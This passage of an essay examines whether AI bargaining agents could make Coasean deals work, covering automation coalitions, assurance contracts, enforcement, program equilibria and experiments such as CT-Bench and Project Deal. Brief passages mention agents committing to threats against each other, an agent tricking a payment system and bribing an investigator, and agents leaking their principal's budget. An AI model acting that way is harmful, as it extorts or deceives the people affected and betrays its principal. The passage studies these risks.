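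Suppose the first family refuses to contribute. The second can buy a cable alone and sell the first family access afterwards, and they would split the value of that access equally. The second family would end up with 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 from the good cable and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 from the cheap one, so it buys the cheap one. The first family gets half of 20, which is 10, more than it would have got by cooperating. The second family could threaten to refuse access, but once the cable is in place, it would lose 10 by refusing.

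The waste here is small, since the families gain 15 in total instead of 16. The greater danger is that each family waits for the other to buy and neither gets electricity. A family can benefit from waiting because the other's money can replace its own. An apple grower and a beekeeper have no such reason to stay out of a negotiation, because each needs what the other provides.

The example assumes that a family can ignore all offers for as long as it likes, and that a family that does so cannot make an early offer of its own. Ellingsen and Paltseva consider the first assumption uncontroversial and the second debatable. Two parties do better in Paltseva and Ellingsen's later model, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, where they reach an efficient result in every equilibrium that meets the model's consistency requirement. With more than two parties and voluntary participation, in some situations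 every such equilibrium is inefficient. A faithful agent could make ignoring offers easier, because its principal would only have to tell it not to reply.

### Ten firms that lay off their own customers

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) apply this reasoning to automation and consider giving every worker an AI agent that bargains for her. They worry that laid-off workers spend less, so a firm that replaces its workers also reduces other firms' sales.

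The model describes an industry of identical firms. Each has the same number of tasks and can give each one to a worker or to a cheaper AI system. The firms decide once, at the same time, what share of their tasks to automate, and they know exactly how layoffs will affect sales. Wages are fixed, and owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. AI produces as much per task as a worker, so all the firms sell the same quantity at the same price, and a fall in spending affects them equally.

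| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of firms | 10 |
| *s* | Saving per automated task (the wage minus the cost of AI) | 0.7 |
| ℓ | Sales the whole industry loses per automated task | 0.35 |
| *k* | How quickly further tasks become harder to automate | 1 |

The amounts are fractions of one wage. AI does a task for 0.3, which saves 0.7. A laid-off worker recovers 30% of her pay through a new job or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so each layoff costs the industry half of 0.7, or 0.35. Compared with an industry that automates nothing, a firm's gain per task is

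*s* × *a* − ℓ × *A* − *k* × *a*² / 2

where *a* is the share of its own tasks that the firm automates and *A* is the average share across all firms. The last term is the cost of fitting AI into the business.

A firm that automates another task bears only a tenth of the lost sales, or 0.035, and its nine rivals bear the rest. It does best by automating (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, or 66.5%, whatever the others do. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and automate (*s* − ℓ)/*k*, or 35%. Each firm gains 0.012 per task when they compete and would gain 0.061 if they decided together. The paper does not give these gains or the ones below, but they follow from its formula. Competition is also worse for workers, whose average income falls to just over half the original wage instead of about three-quarters.

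### What can the workers' agents achieve?

Suppose the workers' agents win a severance payment for every task a firm automates. Automation then saves the firm less, and laid-off workers have more to spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the payment narrows the gap between how much the firms automate when they decide separately and how much they would if they decided together, but closes it only if it replaces all the income the workers lose.

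They trace this limit to who bears the harm. When one firm automates, it ignores the sales its rivals lose. The firm's own workers do not bear that loss, and workers who keep their jobs at rival firms still earn their full wage, so they have nothing to negotiate about with the firm that automated. A severance payment could reach the right level by luck. In the example, about 0.33 per task would bring automation down to 35%, but a self-interested worker and firm have no reason to settle on that figure.

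A worker's agent could also offer a pay cut to save her job. The paper finds separately that falling wages can stop firms from automating but do not remove the gap once automation is profitable. Lower wages also reduce the spending that firms depend on. If pay in the example fell to 0.3, which is the cost of AI, a worker who kept her job would have no more to spend than one who had lost it.

So the deal has to be between firms. If *M* of the *N* firms agree to maximise their joint profit, each of those *M* firms automates (*s* − *M*ℓ/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, which is ℓ(1 − *M*/*N*)/*k* more than would be best for all *N* firms. If nine of ten firms join, the gap is 3.5 percentage points, and only an agreement that includes all ten closes it.

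Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that all ten firms would ever agree. Automation is profitable for each firm whatever its rivals do, so no firm will keep a non-binding promise to hold back. Firms also can't see how much their rivals automate, and they can't easily undo automation. These are objections to non-binding agreements, and Krier's proposal relies on binding ones. But even if courts enforced every contract perfectly, each firm would still have to want to sign.

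### Why the agreement shrinks to three

The table shows what happens if the firms inside an agreement always choose the level of automation that is best for them as a group. Firms outside it always automate 66.5%.

| Firms in the agreement | Share of tasks that members automate | Gain per task, members | Gain per task, outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.012 |
| 2 | 63% | 0.012 | 0.014 |
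| 3 | 59.5% | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 56% | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 52.5% | 0.021 | 0.036 |
| 6 | 49% | 0.027 | 0.048 |
| 7 | 45.5% | 0.034 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 42% | 0.042 | 0.080 |
| 9 | 38.5% | 0.051 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.061 | – |

With all ten firms in the agreement, each gains 0.061. If one leaves, it gains 0.100 and the remaining nine gain 0.051 each, which still leaves them much better off than without an agreement.

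Whether a firm wants to leave depends on two effects. It can raise its automation by (*M* − 1)ℓ/(*Nk*), from the agreed level to the one that maximizes its own profit. Its profit falls with the square of the distance from that best level, so it gains *k*/2 times the square of the increase, or (*M* − 1)²ℓ²/(2*kN*²). But the remaining *M* − 1 firms no longer take its losses into account. Each of them automates ℓ/(*Nk*) more, and each extra unit costs the departing firm ℓ/*N*, so it loses (*M* − 1)ℓ²/(*kN*²) in total.

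The gain is larger than the loss whenever *M* − 1 is greater than 2, so a firm wants to leave any agreement of four or more. With three firms the gain and loss are equal, so no firm benefits from leaving, and with two firms a firm loses by leaving. For a firm that leaves the group of ten, the gain is about 0.050 and the loss about 0.011.

This limit does not depend on the saving *s* or the number of firms, as long as every firm automates some but not all of its tasks. Even in an industry with a thousand firms, an agreement would hold with only three members, who would make almost no difference to total sales. Cheaper negotiation does not change the result because the calculation already assumes that negotiation is free.

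This reasoning assumes that a departing firm expects the others to stay. A more patient agent would look further ahead. A firm that leaves a group of eight gets 0.063 at first, up from 0.042, but others then have reason to follow, one after another. The group settles at five, because a further departure would set off a collapse to three. The first firm to leave then gets only 0.036, less than it had as a member. So if every firm reasons this way, eight of the ten can hold together and secure about three-quarters of the improvement available from full agreement. The two firms outside still each gain almost twice as much as a member.

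### Evidence from treaties

Countries that share an atmosphere are in a similar position, and economists have studied their treaties for decades. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce such a treaty, so it has to be in each country's interest to join and remain. Barrett concludes from both of his models that treaties can do little to improve matters when many countries share the resource. Standard models in which damage rises in proportion to emissions also produce a limit of three members. The limits match because lost sales in the automation model likewise rise in proportion to layoffs.

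The limit changes with the assumptions. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, finds that three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while even 200 can sustain it on others. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) found that stable agreements did not get any larger when some countries suffered more from pollution than others, although parties that differ might be expected to cooperate more easily than identical ones by dividing the work between them.

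Laboratory evidence supports part of this theory. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* reports experiments in which few players joined a coalition whose rules made members act fully in their joint interest. A demanding agreement does the most good per member, but it gives each party more to gain by staying out.

The automation example is less certain than the theory behind it. It covers one industry and one decision, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a structural weakness rather than a crisis already under way. If new jobs replaced all the lost wages, ℓ would be zero and there would be nothing to negotiate about. If the new jobs paid better than the old ones, firms would automate too little. The paper also shows that the gap widens if AI produces more per task than a worker does, because each firm then also hopes to take sales from its rivals, even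 though none gains sales from the others if they all automate.

### All ten or none

In the calculation above, the remaining firms keep their agreement after one leaves. If the contract instead takes effect only when all ten sign, a firm that refuses prevents the agreement and gains 0.012 instead of 0.100. It gains 0.061 if all ten sign. If another firm refuses, signing makes no difference, because the contract never takes effect. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, and it is much better when the other nine have signed. The contract that banned night running in the courtyard worked the same way.

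But suppose the tenth firm refuses anyway. The other nine can respect the contract and let it lapse, which leaves them with 0.012 each, or they can sign a new one without the tenth firm and gain 0.051. They prefer the new contract, so a tenth firm that foresees this will refuse and collect its 0.100. The all-or-nothing clause works only if the nine can commit in advance to making no smaller deal and the tenth firm believes them.

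The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, would become binding only if enough countries ratified it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, judges that this condition did little to change countries' behaviour. When the United States announced that it would not ratify, the other countries kept the treaty, and Canada and Japan asked for and got more generous accounting of the carbon their forests and land absorb. These concessions kept more countries in the treaty but meant that it reduced emissions by less.

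Conditional offers by single parties have not done much better. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy on the condition that other rich countries adopted it too. They refused, and the Community dropped the tax. Before Kyoto, the Europeans offered to cut emissions by 15% if the others did the same. The others refused again, but Europe agreed to cut its emissions by 8% anyway. Europe fully carried out its threat to do nothing in the first case and only partly in the second, but neither threat brought the others in. Some of those countries may not have wanted the deal, and a party that prefers no agreement has no reason to join because of an all-or-nothing clause.

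Barrett contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose members can deny outsiders the low tariffs they grant each other. During a dispute over American steel tariffs in 2002 and 2003, neither the United States nor the European Union considered leaving. Bargaining agents could look for similar benefits to attach to an agreement. The courtyard households might share a workshop or a bulk electricity contract open only to those who keep quiet at night. The benefit must be worth more than free riding, and the members must be willing to withhold it. As with the island cable, they may prefer to sell it to outsiders.

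Agents that can commit their principals within a second could also turn the negotiation into a race to refuse. If the tenth firm irrevocably instructs its agent never to sign, and does so before the other nine have committed themselves, their best response is to go on without it, so each firm would like to do this first. If several firms refuse at the same time, the agreement may be too small to be worth much.

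### A contract that pays if it fails

Another weakness of an all-or-nothing contract is that it fails if all ten households expect it to. A household that expects somebody else to refuse gains nothing by signing, so it may not bother.

In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy called a dominant assurance contract. In an ordinary assurance contract, as on a crowdfunding site, people pay only if enough others pledge. In Tabarrok's version, if too few people sign, the sponsor also pays a bonus to everyone who did.

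Suppose a sponsor offers the ten households in the courtyard a ban on running the machines at night, which takes effect only if all ten sign. If they all sign, each household pays the sponsor 1. If not, the sponsor pays 0.5 to each household that signed, and all the machines keep running at night.

| What the other nine do | This household signs | This household refuses |
|---|---|---|
| All sign | −1 | −7 |
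| At least one refuses | −6.5 | −7 |

Signing is now strictly better in both rows, so a household's best choice doesn't depend on what it expects its neighbours to do. All ten sign, the sponsor earns 10, and nobody receives the bonus. Bargaining agents suit this arrangement because they can read the terms, work out that signing is best and sign within seconds. A sponsor could offer thousands of such contracts at little cost.

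However, the sponsor has to know roughly what the deal is worth to everyone. If one household secretly values a night's running at 12, it refuses, and the sponsor owes the other nine a total of 4.5. The bonus gives free riders a reason to sign but doesn't persuade a sincere holdout. It may also attract people who expect the contract to fail and sign only to collect the bonus, possibly under several false names.

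The sponsor could protect itself against holdouts by requiring fewer signatures. If eight are enough, and the fee and bonus stay the same, then exactly eight households sign. Each signer ends at −3 and would end at −7 if it withdrew, since the ban would fail. The two that stay out end at 1 each. The contract can then take effect despite up to two sincere holdouts, but if there are none, two other households stay out to free-ride.

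The bonus also doesn't stop the nine firms from making a smaller deal after the tenth refuses. They would collect the bonus, sign a new contract among themselves and gain 0.051 each, while the tenth firm would again get 0.100. To prevent this, the first contract would have to forbid its signers from making a second one. All nine would later want to break that clause, and the tenth firm would be glad if they did, so the clause needs an enforcer that none of the ten can persuade to waive it.

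## Who enforces the agreements that agents make?

To enforce an agreement, somebody has to observe what each party does, judge whether it breaks the agreement, and impose the consequence. Obadia's claim that AI is collapsing the costs of such tasks is plausible for observing and judging, which largely consist of reading records and comparing them with the terms. Imposing a consequence takes power over someone's money, property or freedom, which a faster computer does not provide.

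In the courtyard, a household that has signed the ban on night running still gains 2 by running its machine. Suppose every household pays a deposit and loses part of it whenever a microphone detects its machine. If the microphone detects half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than 4 to outweigh that gain. If it also wrongly registers a silent household as noisy on one night in ten, the penalty has to be higher. For a penalty *F*, a noisy household expects to lose *F*/2 per night and a silent one *F*/10. The difference must exceed 2, so *F* must exceed 5, and a household that keeps the agreement still loses about 0.5 per night on average. Better evidence and better judgement allow smaller penalties, but somebody still has to hold the deposits.

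### What escrow can and cannot cover

Krier concedes that some of these contracts might cost more to enforce than they are worth. He expects automated escrow and reputation systems to solve this by replacing legal battles with nearly instant computation. How well this works depends on what was promised.

| Promise | Evidence | What escrow can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 4 to drive down a street | The truck's location | Release the payment |
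| Deliver a data file | The file itself | Release the payment when the file passes a check |
| Keep a machine off at night | A meter or microphone | Take a deposit, if the reading is right |
| Automate only 35% of a firm's tasks | Records that the firm controls | Little, unless an auditor can inspect the firm |

Escrow suits the truck and the data file because software can control the money and check the evidence. It suits the courtyard less well because a household can muffle the microphone with a blanket, and forfeiting a deposit does not make up for the neighbours' lost sleep. If a new machine makes a night's running worth 12, its owner gains 11 by breaking the ban, so losing a deposit of 5 would not deter the owner.

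The agreement among ten firms to limit automation is harder to enforce, because the firms cannot see how much the others automate. A firm that openly leaves the agreement raises its gain per task from 0.061 to 0.100. If it stays and cheats in secret, it gets 0.111, because the other nine keep to the agreement. If an auditor would catch one cheating firm in twenty, the penalty needed to deter cheating would be about one full wage per task, so a firm with 10,000 tasks would have to put about 10,000 wages at risk. The auditor would also have to decide what counts as automation, because a firm could keep a worker on each task just to approve the AI system's work.

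A reader commenting on Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute website suggests that someone with a more powerful agent might trick the payment system and then bribe the official who investigates. Cheap monitoring offers little protection against a party that controls what the monitor sees.

Quick, easy negotiation can also weaken enforcement. Suppose nine of the ten firms want to rule out a smaller deal without the tenth. Each deposits 0.10 per task, and the deposits go to a charity if they sign one. This penalty exceeds the 0.039 each would gain from that deal, but the nine can offer the charity a tenth of the money to return the rest. The charity does better by accepting, because it gets nothing if they keep their word. Agents could arrange this in seconds. The firms could prevent it by using software that nobody can override and that destroys the deposits if they sign, but then they could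 not correct a mistake or respond to changed circumstances.

### Programs that read each other

Computer scientists and economists have studied a way to make promises credible without a court. They start from the prisoner's dilemma, which is the courtyard problem with two players. In one version, each player can take 2 from the other's payoff to add 1 to its own.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
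|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting is better in both columns, so both players defect and get 1 each. Now suppose each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before choosing. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains, Moshe Tennenholtz used this set-up in 2004 to define a program equilibrium, a pair of programs where neither player can gain by replacing their own.

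One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 2. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and gets at most 1. The players cooperate even though they meet only once, because neither can prepare to cheat without changing the code that the other program reads. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the rule back to papers from the 1980s.

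The rule is fragile. If one programmer adds a comment, which doesn't change what the program does, the two programs are no longer identical and both defect. Agents from different companies would rarely have the same code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses less fragile programs, including one that cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. When both programs use this rule, each one's choice depends on the other's, but a theorem of logic shows that under suitable conditions the proof exists and both cooperate.

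Another program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does in the simulation. If the other program works the same way, the simulation contains a further simulation, and so on, but the chain ends after 20 programs on average. With three players, each program has to simulate two others unless it cooperates outright, so each run starts 1.9 new ones on average. Ten levels down, there are about 600 runs on average, and the process usually never finishes. The crude rule about identical code works better for large groups such as the courtyard's ten households, since each program only has to compare its text with nine others.

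Reading code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. A program that always defects is still the best reply to another program that always defects. More generally, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states that two programs that each play their part of an ordinary equilibrium, regardless of the other program, also form a program equilibrium. Two households that expect each other to defect can therefore both keep their machines running even if their agents are perfectly transparent.

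### Conditional commitments support good and bad outcomes

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extends the idea from programs to any device that commits a player in advance. In one of its examples, a divorcing couple can each hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A tough lawyer always fights, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and fights everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse, so both spouses can hire one and settle. Bargaining agents could take the place of the lawyers.

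Their theorem covers every two-player game with a finite number of choices. Voluntary commitments can make any outcome an equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee itself whatever the other did. The outcome can be an average over a lottery. Each player's commitment device follows the agreed plan if the other player has committed to the same plan, and otherwise does the other player as much harm as possible. A player can always decline to commit and play the original game. The same method works with more players if those who punish a deviation can coordinate.

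The devices must respond to each other's rules, not to each other's final actions. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that both promise to undercut any competitor by $50, so no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Two agents with similar instructions might lower their prices in an endless loop.

The parties can also use the theorem to share something they cannot divide. Each submits a sealed number, 1 or 2. If the numbers match, the first party gets the item, and if they differ, the second does. A party that picks at random has an even chance of getting the item, whatever the other picks. They therefore don't need a trusted person to toss a coin, but somebody still has to make the loser honour the result.

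Many of the outcomes that commitments can support are bad for somebody. Shops often promise to match any competitor's price. A shop that cuts its price then wins no customers, because its rivals' prices fall automatically, so every shop can charge its customers what a monopolist would. The players who make the commitments may also gain unequally. In the game above, one player could end up with 2.4 and the other with 1.2, and this can be as stable as 2 each.

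With so many possible equilibria, the parties need a way to settle on one. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with a huge stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. Talking beforehand makes that fairly likely, so easy communication helps here, although the two sides may still want different contracts.

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to players with private information. Each player agrees to reveal what they know only if the others do the same, and reveals nothing to a player who deviates. In principle, this allows every efficient outcome, but a resident still cannot prove how much she dislikes noise.

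### Would agents also commit to threats?

An agent that can make a credible promise can also make a credible threat. Suppose the first player's program cooperates 60% of the time if the other program always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. The second player can see this before choosing a program. If it always cooperates, it gets 1.2 on average and the first player gets 2.4. If it refuses, both get 1. A faithful agent for the second player should accept, even though the player would get 2 if both sides always cooperated.

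The second player can protect itself by committing first. If its program already defects against anything that does not always cooperate, the first player does best by always cooperating, and both get 2. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before the other. If both submit the 60% program at the same time, both defect and get 1, because neither program always cooperates. Both agents have served their principals faithfully, but the principals are no better off than they would have been without commitments.

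Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that aligning AI systems does not reduce the risk of catastrophic bargaining failure between them enough. Torges also thinks that people cannot safely leave the problem to the AI systems, and that developers are better placed to solve it by coordinating. The small game supports the claim about alignment, but it does not show how often real agents would make incompatible threats. People who expect to deal with each other again have a reason to avoid a reputation for extortion.

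A designer could try to limit which commitments agents can make. *Commitment Design* (Xiong 2018), a preliminary draft, proves that a suitable protocol can always lead to an efficient outcome, but an efficient outcome can still be very unequal. This solution also needs an enforcer to run the protocol and keep agents from making threats outside it.

### A program does not bind its principal

Suppose a household's agent publishes a program that keeps the machine off at night, and the neighbours verify every line. The owner can still switch the machine on by hand, because the program binds the agent but not the principal. This can't happen in the theory, where only the program can act for the player.

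The household could give up the switch and fit a lock that only the agent can open. It would then need a way to open the lock in an emergency, which would also provide a way around the ban. A firm has many more ways to act without its agent. It can use other software, instruct its managers in person or use a second agent hidden from the first. Escrow works for payments because the principal has already given up control of the money.

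The other parties also have to know that the code they read is the code that runs. Secure chips can help by signing a record of the program they execute. Even then, nobody can reliably prove how a large language model will behave from the billions of numbers that make it up. It might be more practical to let the language model negotiate, then carry out the agreement with a short program that both sides can understand.

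### An experiment with coded contracts

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested this combination in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. In their game, CT-Bench, two agents each try to cross a board of sixteen red, blue and green squares. Each step uses up one chip of the square's colour. One agent starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and both have 2 green ones. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left; otherwise it scores nothing.

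The agents can promise to pay for each other's steps later in the game. An agent may therefore help its partner early and then find that the partner will not, or cannot, help in return. On average across six models, 32% of these promised payments failed, ranging from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models.

In other games, the agents could first negotiate a contract about which squares each would provide chips for. For a coded contract, a separate AI model turned their agreement into a list, and both agents had to accept it. Software then transferred the chip when a player reached a listed square. For a contract in ordinary language, an AI judge reread the negotiation on every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move.

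| | No contract | Ordinary language | Coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reward, as a share of the maximum | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Both players reach the goal, on boards where each needs the other | 61% | 46% | 79% |
| Failure rate of promises outside the contract | 32% | 33% | 29% |

Coded contracts helped, but they did little to make the agents more reliable. Promises that the contract did not cover failed at almost as high a rate as before, but the agents depended on them less and made 38% fewer of them. On boards where only one player needed help, that player's reward was 68% higher with a coded contract, while the stronger player's reward hardly changed.

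The details suggest that coded contracts helped because agents no longer had to trust each other to keep promises later. When agents swapped chips on the spot, which removed the need for trust, coded contracts raised the joint reward only from 0.81 to 0.84. What the contract covered also mattered. Under another kind of coded contract, software made the agents share points after reaching the goal. The joint reward was only 0.78, because agents could still fail to cooperate on the way there.

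Contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contract on boards where each player needed the other. The judge was not the main cause, since it made only 3 errors in the 1,155 moves it approved. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the two players together needed help with four, so they still had to make deals during play. They proposed 3.0 such deals per game with a coded contract and only 1.4 with an ordinary-language one. Agents that refused a deal often explained that they already had a contract, even though it did not cover enough squares to get them to the goal, and even perfect enforcement would do little to help a party with that misunderstanding.

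The experiment has only two players, and each model plays against a copy of itself. Wyse and colleagues ran most models only once per board, and the six models are no longer among the strongest. The game also removes the hardest part of enforcement, because software tracks every step and controls every chip, and principals cannot move pieces themselves. The results therefore apply more readily to digital payments than to promises about what happens inside a firm.

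### Promises by those who hold power

Courts can enforce many promises that software can't, but courts depend on the state. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, Acemoglu (2002) asks what happens when the state, or the group that controls it, is a party to the deal. If the Coase theorem applied to politics, a society would adopt efficient policies whoever held power. A ruler with a wasteful policy could give it up in return for a share of the gains, and everyone would be better off.

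Acemoglu argues that such deals often fail even when both sides would gain, because nobody can enforce them and neither side can trust the other to carry them out. A ruler who promises low taxes keeps the power to raise them. If the ruler gives up power in return for a pension, the citizens can stop paying it, and the former ruler cannot force them to resume.

His model shows when a ruler might keep a promise anyway. Suppose farmers can grow a harvest worth 100 with effort that costs them 50. They could instead gain 20 by growing food in hidden gardens, where the ruler can't tax it. So they will farm openly if the tax is no more than 30. But the ruler sets the tax after the harvest and could take all 100. The farmers would then grow food only in their gardens from then on.

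If the ruler values each year's income at 80% of the previous year's, an endless series of payments of 30 is worth 150 today. This is more than the 100 the ruler would get by seizing the harvest, so the ruler keeps the promise. Now suppose the ruler also has a one in five chance of losing power each year. The payments are then worth only 83, and the ruler does better by seizing the harvest. The farmers can respond by growing less, to leave less to seize. With a harvest of 64 and a tax of just over 23, the ruler has no reason to break the promise, but the farmers are barely better off than in their gardens. With an enforceable contract, they could have grown the full harvest.

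Acemoglu compares the two Koreas to show that societies can keep very bad policies for a long time. Income per person was about the same in 1950, but by the end of the century it was more than ten times higher in the South. He argues that the North's leaders benefited from their policies and so kept them long after the harm was clear. The comparison shows how much harm bad policies can do, but it cannot show that an enforceable promise would have persuaded the leaders to change them. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a more direct laboratory test, in which the experimenters could enforce players' commitments and groups achieved better results when players had more ways to make them.

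Krier calls this problem tricky. He replies that agents would make public dealings more transparent, which would make bribery and seizure more politically damaging. He would also automate audits, public spending monitoring and dispute settlement, and use agents to look for corruption.

These measures should work fairly well against officials who have somebody above them. If a minister steals 5 from a budget of 100 with false invoices, software that reads every invoice may find the theft, and a court can punish the minister. But when a ruler takes the farmers' harvest, they can see and judge the act without an audit, and they still have no one who can punish the ruler. The ruler may also control the auditing software or ignore its findings.

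Transparency can still help if it makes citizens more likely to act. In one version of Acemoglu's model, citizens can try to replace the ruler at some loss to themselves, but they never do if they expect the next ruler to behave the same way. Bargaining agents might reduce that loss and help people agree in advance which broken promises should lead to a ruler's removal. The ruler would then have a reason to keep those promises, but also a reason to shut down the agents, or the computers they run on, before breaking one.

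## Do stronger agents and richer principals get their way?

Even if a court enforces every promise, a strong party can still get its way when the parties negotiate the terms. It may have more to fall back on if the talks fail, an agent that bargains better, or many agents that work together more easily than the other side's. Giving everyone equally good agents would remove only the advantage in bargaining skill.

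### What each side has to fall back on

Suppose an individual and a firm can share 100 if they make a deal, and each gets 10 if they don't. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory of such cases to the mathematician John Nash, who proposed a solution in 1950. In Nash's solution, each party gets its outside option (what it would get without a deal) plus half of what the deal adds. Here the deal adds 80, so each party gets 10 + 40 = 50.

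Now suppose the firm finds another partner and could get 50 without the individual. The deal then adds only 40, so the individual gets 10 + 20 = 30 and the firm gets 50 + 20 = 70. Both agents are still faithful and equally skilled, and the firm never has to work with the other partner.

Nash's solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their outside options. If those options are worth *d* to the individual and *D* to the firm, the individual's share *x* maximises (*x* − *d*)(100 − *x* − *D*), which gives *x* = 50 + (*d* − *D*)/2.

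| Individual's outside option | Firm's outside option | What the deal adds | Individual gets | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| 30 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 10 | 88 | 2 | 11 | 89 |

A weak party still gains by signing, as the needier players did on the unequal boards of CT-Bench. But in the last row, the individual gains only 1, and the firm would lose little by refusing if she asked for more.

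Poverty can weaken the individual's bargaining position even if the outside options are equal. Nash's solution depends on how much each party values the money, and someone with no savings may need the first 30 far more than the next 30. Suppose she and the firm are dividing 100, neither gets anything without a deal, the firm values every unit equally, and a total of *w* is worth √*w* to her. If she has no savings and receives *x*, the product √*x* × (100 − *x*) is largest when *x* is about 33. If she has savings of 100, she gets about 48. An agent that faithfully acts on how badly she needs the deal therefore settles for less when she is poorer.

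Someone who needs money quickly is also an impatient bargainer. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer's agent and a seller's agent took turns proposing a supply contract. Each round of delay cut the deal's value to 90% of its previous level for a patient party and 40% for a very impatient one, and both agents knew these figures. The patient side got the larger share, but less than theory predicted. Buyers got 71% of the gain when they were the patient side, compared with a predicted 91% or so, and 40% when the seller was, compared with about 13%.

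Agents in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tended to concede more when a scenario gave them a good alternative and plenty of time, and less when they were in a weak position. The agents in the supply experiment may have behaved differently because their instructions included a formula for the cost of delay. For now, a poor outside option may therefore hurt an individual less than Nash's solution predicts. But conceding more from a strong position is a mistake, and firms have good reason to pay for agents that don't make it.

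An individual could also gain by telling her agent to bargain as if she were in no hurry. Liang and Xu found that, for sellers whose deals actually lost 30% of their value each round, seven of the nine models did best on average when told that the loss was only 10%. However, the buyers' agents took the false figure as fact. Real buyers would have reason to doubt it, since every seller would like to seem patient.

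### Can a firm buy a better bargainer?

In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (June 2025), Jan Kulveit imagines that everyone has a perfectly loyal AI representative. For illustration, he supposes that individuals start with 60% of the world's capacity to pursue goals, and corporations and states with 20% each. He thinks it would be strange if individuals got loyal agents but corporations and governments did not, and these organisations could spend much more on computing power.

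Kulveit expects unequal AI agents to widen the advantage that rich firms already get from hiring better lawyers than most people can afford, rather than just preserve it. A corporation currently relies on human brains, so on many questions it can be no cleverer than the best person it employs, and an individual can sometimes outsmart it. AI removes this limit, because the corporation can buy a stronger model and let it think for longer. He expects a cheap personal agent to lose to that. But he admits that this is unclear without a theory of how differences in cognitive power affect bargains, and his group had cut its experiments on the question to almost nothing for lack of funding.

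Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tested unequal agents on its own staff in *Project Deal*. Each of 69 employees received a budget of $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting them. The market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Afterwards, the employees exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus runs, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

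The weaker agents did worse as both buyers and sellers. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, differences of 12 to 13% of the mean price of about $20. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. The price estimates may overstate how much better Opus haggles, because it may also have been better at finding promising partners.

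The employees hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. When they answered, they could see the results of all four runs, unlike customers in a real market. Krier expects competition to protect people, because they will quickly identify and abandon agents that exploit them. They seem less likely to do so with an agent that is loyal but slightly outmatched. Tougher instructions might not help either, since telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect on prices once the analysis accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

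An earlier study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern when agents running on older models haggled over cars, electronics and houses. Compared with deals in which the strong model DeepSeek-R1 represented both sides, buyers who used one of three weaker models against it paid 1 to 2% more, and sellers who did so received 7 to 14% less. A larger budget did not always help buyers, because their agents then bargained less hard. Some agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price.

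Liang and Xu also paired unequal models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Buyer's share of the gain | Seller's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 58.1% |

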